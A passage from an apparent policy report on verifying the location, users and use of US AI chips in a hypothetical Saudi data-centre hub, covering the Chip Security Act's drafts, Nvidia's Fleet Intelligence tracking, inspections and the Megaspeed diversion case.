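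Visits can be staged. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm while inspectors looked at the replica servers. The defendants include a co-founder of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking every representative's credentials against the names submitted in advance, testing that the equipment works and looking for disturbed labels. In Riyadh, BIS might need Saudi help to tell whether a commercial registration or an identity card was real. BIS could rely less on that help if it suspected the host of protecting the operator.

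The IAEA's experience in Iraq is another reason not to rely on visits alone. Its early safeguards focused on individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began assessing a state's nuclear capabilities as a whole. BIS could likewise compare what it sees in Hub A with Saudi import records, electricity use and the operator's purchases of spare parts, though Saudi Arabia or its companies hold much of that information too.

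### Whose consent each check needs

BIS can make the operator's cooperation a condition of the authorisation. It cannot bind Saudi Arabia or G that way, but it can withhold the authorisation until both have given written assurances.

| Check | Saudi Arabia | State G | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark server elsewhere in Riyadh | Permission to run it, if Saudi law requires any | None | Connects the GPUs |
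| Visit by BIS officials | Visas and consent to official work on its territory | Consent, if the agreement protects the premises | Opens the hall |
| Cameras or a video tour | Possibly, for imported equipment | Probably, if images could reveal protected data | Installs or carries the camera |
| Return of a GPU to the US embassy | Allows the delivery | Probably, if the agreement protects the equipment | Removes and sends the GPU |

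In a Private Hub, G is also the operator, so its refusal would block every check done in the hall. In Hub B, H would have little basis to object to an inspector who read serial numbers and did not open customers' files.

The landmark needs the least cooperation, but whoever controls it can falsify its timings. Saudi authorities could enter an ordinary server room in Riyadh far more easily than the US embassy, whose premises are inviolable. A landmark in the embassy would still send its messages over Saudi cables, but whoever controlled the cables could only add delay. Saudi Arabia might object that timing chips is not a function of a diplomatic mission, so it would be wise to settle that beforehand.

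A return request would bring the hardware to the inspectors instead. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS choose serial numbers at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip's identifiers and look for swapped serial numbers or replicas before returning it. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. These sites would need secure storage and trained staff, so the plan would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

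At Hub A, a request for one GPU would usually mean sending four, because Nvidia's current 72-GPU racks hold GPUs in trays of four. Requesting a random sample of 60 GPUs at once would remove about 55 trays, or 220 GPUs, which is nearly a fifth of the hall. Requesting five a month would be more manageable. If 5 per cent of the GPUs were missing, each month's requests would have about a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a year's requests about 95 per cent. If G's law protected the data on any storage drives in the trays, the operator would have to remove those drives before sending the trays.

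The deadline can show that a GPU was not far away, but 48 hours is long enough to bring one in from another country. A van can drive from Bahrain to Riyadh in several hours, and a cargo flight from China takes less than a day. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, which makes it harder to send a chip secretly from an unauthorised place. Having the courier collect the tray from Hub A within two or three hours would be a stronger test, but it still would not show whether the tray had spent the previous month there or in Hub B.

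### The chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for international inspections of one state's facility on another's territory. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available from the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes the "Host State", where the facility is located, from the "Inspected State Party", to which it belongs. The duties depend on which of them has joined the treaty.

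| States that have joined | Duty under the Convention | Equivalent for Hub A |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The inspected state carries out the inspection duties, and the host facilitates and supports the visit | G opens the hall, and Saudi Arabia lets the inspectors reach it |
| Only the state with the facility | It must take all necessary measures to secure access, including the host's acceptance of inspectors | G has to persuade Saudi Arabia |
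| Only the host | It must take the measures required of both host and inspected state | Saudi Arabia has to secure access to a hall that G controls |

Under the annex, both states receive the list of proposed inspectors in advance and may reject individuals, but once a state has notice of a particular inspection, it may not try to remove anyone already on the team. The host may send its own escort alongside the inspected state's. Inspectors, their papers and their samples have diplomatic protection, and inspectors must respect the laws of the states concerned. Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also requires the inspected or host state to ensure the team's immediate entry into the territory and do everything in its power to ensure safe conduct.

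An agreement between the United States, Saudi Arabia and G could copy most of this. Approving inspectors' names in advance would prevent a visa dispute on the day of a visit, and a Saudi escort might make US officials more acceptable in a Riyadh data centre. The states could also agree on what inspectors may photograph and whether they may remove a tray.

The comparison has limits. Chemical weapons inspectors work for an international organisation whose members have consented to inspections by treaty, whereas BIS is an agency of one government and Hub A's operator is a private company. BIS could send an independent auditor instead, which both states might find easier to accept, but the United States does not yet have an accreditation system for such auditors. Under the Convention, a state that cannot secure access must demonstrate that it took all necessary measures, which may clear it of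 blame. But a well-documented refusal of access would leave BIS no more certain where the GPUs are or how they are used.

### Future chips and present possession

Saudi Arabia has good reasons not to seize a hub's GPUs. Hub A's 1,152 are about 3 per cent of the 35,000 that the United States authorised for Humain in 2025, and Saudi Arabia plans for several hundred thousand. Amazon's cloud business was due to open its first Saudi region in December 2026 and to provide up to 50 megawatts with Humain by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). A seizure would put all of that at risk and alarm every other guest state. The United States has already used chip supply as leverage. EnterpriseAM reported in 2025 that Saudi access to US chips depended on avoiding Chinese AI technology such as Huawei's, but that it was unclear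 how anyone would enforce this.

Investors still allow for the risk. Stephen Beard, who arranges property deals for Knight Frank in Dubai, called the hub law "optically a fantastic move" in Computer Weekly, then asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, the legal scholar Ian Walden wonders whether a host would treat a server rack like a consular post. Laura Kask, an Estonian lawyer, explains there that Estonia signed its own agreement with Luxembourg instead of relying on general diplomatic law because it did not want to be the first to test the question in court.

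The prospect of future chips is a much better safeguard against an open seizure than against quiet misuse. Everyone would notice if Saudi police took over Hub A. If the operator let an unauthorised company use the GPUs and Saudi officials ignored it, the kingdom would risk its supply only if the United States found out, and the United States would partly depend on Saudi permission to investigate. BIS could reduce that dependence by treating a refused visit as grounds to delay the next shipment, even without proof of a diversion.

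This leverage would be weakest in a serious political crisis, when Saudi Arabia might expect to lose its supply whatever it did. It also shrinks as deliveries arrive. Once the last GPU in a contract is running in Riyadh, the United States can withhold only repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips.

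## What proposed tracking mandates would require

BIS can make a location check a condition of an export licence, but no US statute requires it to. The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips in every foreign country, including Saudi Arabia. The first version of the bill would have required verifying where chips are. Later versions focus on whether a chip has gone illegally to a country such as China, and they would let the Commerce Department accept evidence that doesn't involve measuring location.

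### The bill's progress to December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill, H.R. 3447, on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas is the lead sponsor of the Senate companion, S. 1705, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve a substitute, which replaces the bill's whole text, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

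Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the House's defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House passed that defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

The same month, Sen. Banks's office shared *Tech* (2026), a news report that the Senate's package of amendments would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment. Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objection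 to all three measures. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House-passed bill with a Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

The remaining obstacle was the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Its chair, Tim Scott, first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so its wording could still differ from every version below.

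### From location to diversion

The fullest recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the March substitute and compares them with the bill as introduced. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted passages closely match the June wording.

| | May 2025, as introduced | March 2026 substitute | June 2026 amendment |
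|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same |
| Main limit on the requirement | Techniques must be feasible | "to the maximum extent practicable" | Must fit Commerce's own recommendations |
| What companies must report | Wrong location, wrong user or tampering | Checks that fail to rule out such diversion, including tampering | The same, if Commerce chooses to require it |
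| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

*Chip Security Act* (2025), the version published by Rep. Huizenga's office, required location verification before a chip left the United States or changed hands abroad. The later wording quoted in the table does not require a location as such. The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds. The embargoed countries include China and Iran but not Saudi Arabia or Bahrain.

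The change affects Hub A most through the duty to report. Under S. 1705 as introduced (U.S. Congress website), anyone holding an authorisation would have to tell BIS about credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location in the application or had gone to a different user. If technicians moved the ninth rack into Hub B, the change of user would trigger a report, and so would the change of location if the application had named the hall. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) kept both grounds.

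Neither ground appears in the reporting rule of March or June 2026. The rack would still be in Riyadh, and nobody would have diverted it to a destination of concern. Moving it without authorisation could still break the EAR, and BIS could still punish that, but the new mechanism would not have to detect it. According to Faisal, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its purpose as tagging chips "so we can tell what country it goes to".

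The later reporting duty is broader in another respect. The original duty applied only if there was credible information that something was wrong, while the later one could apply when a check simply fails to confirm that all is well. If a cut cable stopped all 1,152 GPUs in Hub A from responding, the operator might have to report them without any sign of theft. The June amendment first allows a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, so operators should not have to report most network faults to BIS.

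A country-level test is also easier to pass. The June amendment sets no distance in kilometres and no minimum number of checks. A reply that could have come from either Dammam or Bahrain, 40 km away, does not show that a chip is still in Saudi Arabia, but neither place is a destination of concern. The verifier would mainly need to exclude Iran, whose coast is more than 200 km from Dammam.

### Chips covered and deadlines

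The June amendment covers the control-list entries for advanced AI chips and the computers containing them, along with related entries and similar products. It applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres. It would cover Hub A's GPUs, but not central processors or chips that mainly route traffic over a computing network. The exclusion for routing chips probably applies to the NVSwitches that could help show which GPUs share a rack.

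The requirement applies to a chip that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. It is most naturally read as covering transactions after the rule takes effect, so GPUs already running in Riyadh would not need a new mechanism to stay there. Selling them later to a company in Jeddah would be an in-country transfer, so the requirement would then apply. Commerce's separate power to check ownership and location covers chips already exported.

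If the president signed the June wording on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to meet these deadlines:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule and basic requirement | End of 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | End of 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms from that study, if any | End of 2030 |

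Rehman considers this far too slow, and points out that Commerce could move faster because the deadlines are upper limits. But the bill's basic requirement may use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so a method that engineers perfected in mid-2027 might have to wait for the later stage.

The first report would examine ways to verify whether someone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip. "Accessed" could include a Chinese company renting GPUs in Hub A over the internet, but the requirement that follows the report covers only diversion. The AI Overwatch Act does mention remote access.

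For the later studies, Commerce would examine resistance to tampering, effects on chip performance and the risk of new security flaws, and estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. It would repeat the work annually for three years. The 2025 text also included a study of workload verification, meaning ways to check what a chip is computing. The June list no longer includes that study, which would have been more relevant to end use than anything on the list.

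Commerce would assess foreign competitors' chips every year. It could waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and the department's other export powers had not solved the problem. The amendment would also require an annual Pentagon report on how China's rocket force uses AI.

Two provisions could matter more to a Saudi hub than to an ordinary data centre. Commerce may require different mechanisms for different regions and parties, so it could demand different evidence from Hub A and Hub B. It must also propose how the rules would work in "nations with data localization laws or data privacy laws", which restrict where data may go or who may see it. Hub A is in Saudi Arabia, but G's law could govern its operator's records. The drafters probably had ordinary national laws in mind, and Commerce would have to decide whether this provision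 also covers foreign law that applies inside a hub.

### What each accepted method would certify

In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) added a list of acceptable mechanisms: site audits or inventories, certification by a US-headquartered company, timing checks against a trusted landmark server, and any other method that Commerce finds can verify location "with significant confidence". The draft joins them with "or", so one could be enough.

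For Hub A, the three named methods would certify different things.

| Method | What a pass would show | A problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Site audit | The auditor found the listed GPUs in the hall that day | A different tenant using them over the network |
| Certification by a US company | The company controls its GPUs and can account for all of them | The company itself moving a rack abroad |
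| Timing check | A device with the GPU's key was within a certain distance | A move into Hub B, or a new operator |

A site audit is the only one of the three that would normally distinguish Hub A from Hub B, because a person has to enter the right room. The draft specifies an audit at the "end-user's approved destination". A rack found next door would fail if the US authorisation named the hall, but might pass if it named only the building. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them.

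Under the second method, a company certifies that it controls its chips. The July 2025 draft would have the US company or its subsidiary confirm that all its covered chips were accounted for. Commerce would also have to find that the company had verifiably certified "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of them. Neither condition mentions a country, an address or a distance.

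Suppose a US cloud company's subsidiary runs Hub A and ships one rack to its own site in Bahrain. It still controls and can account for every GPU, so its certificate remains accurate. But the shipment is a reexport, which an authorisation limited to Hub A would not cover. If Saudi Arabia instead gave the hall to another company, the certificate would no longer be accurate, even though the GPUs stayed in their racks.

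Certification can still be useful. Smugglers usually need someone to give up control of the chips, so a company that has run its own machines continuously can offer good evidence that nobody has stolen them. It would also know where they were, even if the certificate didn't require it to say. But the company is reporting on itself, and it could keep complete control of its GPUs while renting their computing power to a customer that US rules exclude.

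The list remained in the 2026 versions. Rehman quotes the audit provision from the March substitute and describes a choice of about four methods, including timing checks. All four are in the June amendment. The drafters had replaced "certifications" with "attestations", which here means statements by a company and is unrelated to the signed reports that GPUs produce. They had also changed the general category at the end of the list from verifying a chip's location to showing that it had not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

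The June amendment expands the US company's certificate to cover repair and disposal, which could help against an operator who reports a working GPU as broken and sells it. On a literal reading, however, the certificate covers repairs only if the company does or directly supervises them, which might leave out repairs by a Saudi contractor working alone.

Another change lets Commerce accept attestations from any entity it considers reliable, which could include Humain or an operator from G. But the condition about secure control still refers only to a US-headquartered entity and its subsidiaries, so a Saudi operator might be allowed to sign an attestation while a US company still had to control the chips. Unless the final text resolves this, American cloud companies could use attestation, the easiest route, while Saudi ones would more often face audits or timing checks.

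### Fleet Intelligence and Saudi operators

Nvidia has started to impose its own tracking requirement. Its Fleet Intelligence software attests GPUs, shows data-centre operators their fleets worldwide and monitors system health, as Martin explains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It assesses location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

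Customers could choose whether to install Nvidia's verification software when it became public in December 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "non-US Neocloud providers" to let them verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the announcement came as Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, prepared to answer questions in Congress about how the company's chips had reached China.

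"Neocloud" is an industry term for newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, unlike giants such as Amazon and Microsoft. It is not a category in the EAR. Nvidia does not define the term or name any country in its paragraph on the requirement, and it gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

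The requirement could therefore cover Saudi operators, but how many depends on Nvidia. Humain could plausibly be covered, since it is not American and provides computing power to others. Amazon's planned Saudi region is a poor fit on both counts. Hub A's operator would probably be covered if it were a specialist cloud company from G with paying subscribers. It might not be if it only hosted G's own systems, and a government running a Private Hub for itself is hardly a cloud provider. Hub B's Saudi service provider could be covered even if Hub A's operator was not.

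The requirement is also Nvidia's own policy, not a US export rule. If Hub A's operator refused to install the software, Nvidia could decline to sell it more GPUs, but the operator's refusal alone would not breach the EAR. BIS could change that by making the software a condition of the authorisation. G might then want to know what the servers send to Nvidia, because records of how busy each GPU is could reveal something about subscribers' work.

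Fleet Intelligence might meet the timing-check option in the bill, though Commerce would first have to accept the landmarks as trusted. The evidence would also be weaker for a hall of H100s, because the tool cannot attest them.

### Feasibility, security and cost

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

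Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. Nvidia's announcement about two weeks later is better evidence, because a company is unlikely to require a tool it thinks cannot work. Software running on more than 100,000 GPUs is hard to call untested, but that number does not show how often the location checks are correct. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News.

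The association's objection was also stronger against the original bill, which required location verification from every covered chip within 180 days. Under the June wording, Commerce could use audits or company certificates where timing did not work, and could not demand techniques that were infeasible when the law passed.

Opponents also object on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the mechanisms could expose US chips to new attacks. Any program that reports on a GPU gives attackers another target, and one flaw could affect many data centres at once. The sponsors responded in part by stating that the bill does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (limiting where a chip will work) or physical hardware changes for location checks. The July 2025 draft likewise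 did not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. By June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for small risks.

These clauses may give Saudi Arabia less reassurance than they seem to. They rule out reading the Act as an order to install a kill switch, but they do not clearly prohibit Commerce from seeking one under other powers, and the amendment expressly preserves Commerce's existing enforcement authority.

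The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time-equivalent staff at $240,000 each per year, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, but the estimate does not list regular inspections of data halls. If Commerce relied heavily on audits, exporters and operators would have to pay for them or BIS would need more staff.

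The budget office concluded that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost industry less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a significant mandate. But it counted only what companies that do not need a licence would spend giving Commerce information. It left out new licence conditions, including the security mechanisms themselves, because nobody is entitled to an export licence. The estimate therefore cannot be used to predict what Hub A's operator would pay for audits, software or staff to investigate failed checks.

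Delay could be a bigger problem for some sellers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that new US rules on remote access already added another layer of compliance for properly vetted customers in Malaysia. He was still willing to use Fleet Intelligence if promising to install it helped those customers get approval.

Supporters hope the United States would ease exports more widely in return for chip tracking. The July 2025 draft described chip security mechanisms as a way to give more foreign partners "streamlined and larger shipments". The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of 'trusted trade' with US partners* similarly argues that continuous location checks would let companies show that they export responsibly without losing speed or profit. Saudi Arabia is a good test of this argument because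 the United States wants to sell there but still approves large purchases company by company.

The June amendment would require Commerce to tell Congress whether export controls could be more flexible for chips with security mechanisms, but it would not require Commerce to relax any licence requirement. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to lead BIS to deny more licences. Approval could become easier for buyers who pass the checks while refusals increase for those who can't or won't. A Saudi buyer would have a stronger claim to easier treatment if BIS mainly feared that the chips would end up in China. Proof that the chips had stayed in Riyadh would not address a concern that Chinese customers were using them remotely.

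## From a verified location to a finding of compliance

Remote customers are one of several reasons why a chip can break US export rules without leaving its rack. To conclude from a fast reply that a GPU in Hub A complies with those rules, a verifier has to accept seven premises:

1. The reply came from a GPU that the US authorisation covers.
2. The GPU was inside the measured region.
3. That region lies within the authorised site.
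4. The site is the hub named in the authorisation.
5. US rules permit the operator and its tenants to have or use the GPU.
6. US rules permit what they are using it for.
7. Nothing relevant has changed since the last check.

If all seven are true, the GPU's location, users and use are within the authorisation. The operator could still have missed a reporting deadline or neglected the security measures it promised, so BIS would need other evidence about reporting and security.

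Avellar and Grunewald divide verification into three kinds. End-location verification checks whether chips are still in authorised places or jurisdictions. End-user verification checks whether the companies that buy or access the chips are legitimate. End-use verification checks whether anyone is using the computing power for a prohibited purpose.

| Premise | Physical, or legal and documentary | Kind of verification |
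|---|---|---|
| Right GPU | Physical, plus a record linking its key to the authorisation | End-location |
| Inside the region | Physical | End-location |
| Region within the site | Physical, once the authorisation has defined the site | End-location |
| Site is the named hub | Legal and documentary | End-location |
| Permitted operator and tenants | Legal and documentary | End-user |
| Permitted use | A legal test applied mostly to the operator's records | End-use |
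| No change since | Both | All three |

If a verifier is 95% sure of each of the seven premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all seven are true is about 70%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on how the possible errors overlap.

### From the reply to the hall

Attestation, combined with a factory record that ties the GPU's key to a serial number in the authorisation, supports the premise that the right GPU answered. But someone with physical access might extract the key and use it on an ordinary server in Riyadh, which would answer in the GPU's place while the GPU went abroad. A verifier can only partly meet this objection. The operator would have to extract a separate key from every GPU it wanted to move, and an inspector who tested a random sample of boards would have a good chance of finding that some were missing. The premise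 is therefore much safer if inspectors visit the hall.

The premise about the measured region is the best supported, because it depends on the speed of light. Using the speed of light in a vacuum as the limit already allows for fast private links, so the main remaining risk is that someone else controls the landmark server. A second landmark controlled by a different party makes false timings easier to detect.

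For Hub A, the premise that the region lies within the authorised site is false. The 225 km circle around the Riyadh landmark contains Hub A, Hub B and every other data centre in the city. Even at the best accuracy Voltgrid News reports, about 20 miles, the circle would cover about 3,200 square kilometres. BIS could make the premise true by defining the authorised site as the whole of Saudi Arabia, but the check would then show only that the GPU was in the right country. BIS would need an inspection or a camera to confirm that the GPU was in the right hall.

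Checking that the site is the named hub requires documents, including the authorisation, the floor plan and the agreement between Saudi Arabia and G. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing the paperwork for a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre, and matching the shipping records against the log of what arrived. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and companies can hide behind obscure corporate structures. A genuine document can also be out of date, for example if Saudi Arabia has since terminated the hub. A recent confirmation from the Saudi authority that approved the hub would help with outdated documents and, because the operator does not write it, with forged ones.

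### Who uses the chips, and for what

An exporter relies on know-your-customer checks to show that the operator is a permitted user. Avellar and Grunewald suggest more thorough checks for high-risk sales, covering the buyer's registration, parent companies, main shareholders, directors and intended use. The exporter or an auditor would then screen the buyer against the Entity List and four other US government lists.

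Owners can hide behind layers of companies, and a screening service with incomplete data will miss them. The checks also take place before the sale, so Avellar and Grunewald consider them unsuitable for continuous monitoring. They propose that accredited auditors review the exporters' work, and that BIS compare the reports with shipping records to find customers nobody has checked. That would help with Hub A's operator but less with its tenants, because Nvidia may never deal with the tenants directly. The operator would have to check them, and BIS would have to trust those checks or audit them.

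The evidence on end use is weaker still. An auditor can compare a customer's declared use with its known line of business, but a front company can choose a business that would plausibly need many GPUs. For cloud providers, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing each customer receives. The provider would calculate this by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds they ran and the number of chips.

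An auditor of Hub A could start by comparing the GPU-hours billed with the electricity readings, which provide a check on the bills because the operator writes them. The hub's 1,152 GPUs can supply at most 829,440 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the bills accounted for 600,000 and the electricity readings suggested that the GPUs had been busy almost all month, the operator would have to explain about 200,000 unbilled GPU-hours.

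A monthly total would not show whether Hub A had crossed the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, which depends on the speed of the chips available to certain customers. A customer that uses 900 GPUs for one day uses as many GPU-hours as one that uses 30 GPUs for 30 days, but has thirty times as much computing power while connected. Customers can also spread their work across several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They also point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may need little computing.

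Avellar and Grunewald rate three of their six location methods, including delay measurement, as highly effective, but rate none of their four methods for checking users and uses above medium. These ratings are judgements, not test results, but they suggest that better location checks would strengthen the part of the argument for compliance that is already strongest.

### Changes between checks

Repeated checks support the premise that nothing has changed, but only for changes they can detect. They would miss a new tenant or a change in a company's legal position, which BIS can make by publishing a notice. If BIS added Hub A's operator to the Entity List, every GPU would give the same reply the next day as before, but the operator would need a US licence for its next replacement GPU.

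BIS could require the operator to report changes of tenant or ownership immediately, and auditors could visit at unpredictable times, which might expose an operator that hid a change. Even so, if a landmark timed Hub A's GPUs every hour but nobody had reviewed the tenants since January, a finding of compliance in June would rest on five-month-old information about them.

### What inspectors found at Megaspeed

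Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in about two years, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore's police and customs have been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and other companies made false declarations when buying servers. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere.

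Nvidia's teams visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported finding no evidence for the claims of diversion. Jensen Huang described these visits to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), he said that some equipment was still in boxes, waiting to be installed. Nvidia's counsel stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of those boxes.

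The visits are reasonable evidence about the servers that Nvidia's staff saw running, but much weaker evidence about the boxes. A delay measurement would not have helped with the boxes, since a GPU in a box cannot respond. Nvidia was also checking on a very large customer, and senators questioned Jensen Huang about an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An independent inspector's report would have carried more weight.

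CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that US authorities, with local law enforcement, inspected Megaspeed in person in Singapore in June 2025. That check alone could not establish where servers in Malaysia were. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could show where the GPUs are now, but shipping and maintenance records would also be needed to show where they were in 2025.

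Press reports have since placed some of the chips in China. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up at data centres in Shanghai. Bloomberg also reported that a company called Shuoyao had pledged a rack of Nvidia GB300s, at a Shanghai site linked to Alice Huang, as security for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg traced the rack to the server maker Gigabyte, and Shuoyao called its ties with Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

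These reports do not necessarily contradict what Nvidia's teams saw in Malaysia. Chips could have left after the visit or come from boxes that the teams did not inspect, and the Shuoyao rack may have reached Shanghai without passing through Megaspeed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's finding that the company continued to import chips after Nvidia stopped selling to it, presumably through other sellers.

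It is also unclear who controlled Megaspeed. Singapore's police investigated Alice Huang, then its chief executive, as one of the company's key controllers, and in February 2026 concluded that they did not have enough evidence that she had committed any offence. But they judged that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role, and Singapore barred her from returning. Stanciuc reports that Nvidia's lawyer, by contrast, told a White House official that Huang was "not as important" in the company as she had made out.

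Reporters had already had difficulty finding Tan Yong Pong, the Singaporean businessman behind Megaspeed. *The Megaspeed Mystery* (Cheong and Lim, 2025) reports that the address of his investment firm was a co-working space, where the receptionist had no record of the firm. A register can list an owner without showing who makes the decisions. Even knowing exactly where every Megaspeed GPU was would not have settled whether the company had complied.

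On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason as a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. The rule does not state that any diversion took place, whereas AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that US authorities alleged Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The day after the listing, Singapore's prime minister said his country would continue its own investigation.

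### Chinese developers using chips remotely

Developers in China can use advanced US chips in Southeast Asia remotely, without anyone smuggling them, so every one of those chips could pass a location check. At the December hearing, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up work on their models.

Much of this use was probably lawful at the time, though that depended on who supplied what to whom. Avellar and Grunewald write that the EAR did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, although BIS could restrict it through licence conditions.

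| Arrangement | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents lawfully supplied chips abroad for civilian work | Generally allowed | New supplies need a licence if the supplier knows the data centre will exceed the threshold |
| The same, but the operator's licence forbids it | Breach of the licence | Breach of the licence |
| A US person helps train a model, knowing it will support Chinese military intelligence | Could need a licence | Could need a licence |
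| A data-centre company with a Chinese parent buys the chips | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The reports Scott cited do not establish which of these arrangements the developers used. Operators that relied on the old guidance also face some risk even under the arrangement in the first row. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "contestable assertions" in the November rule about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese customers remotely, so BIS may take a stricter view of past use than the industry did.

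BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. If a data centre already above the threshold misses the February 2027 licence deadline and keeps serving the same customers, its GPUs will go from permitted to prohibited use without changing location or owner.

### How far a pass lowers the risk

An example with invented numbers can show how much the value of a location check depends on the kind of violation. Suppose a GPU has a 5% chance of being involved in a violation. A compliant GPU passes 98% of location checks and fails the rest because of network faults. A GPU moved to an unauthorised country passes 10%, because the operator has found a way to fake some replies. A GPU involved in a violation that leaves it in place, such as renting it to a prohibited customer, also passes 98%.

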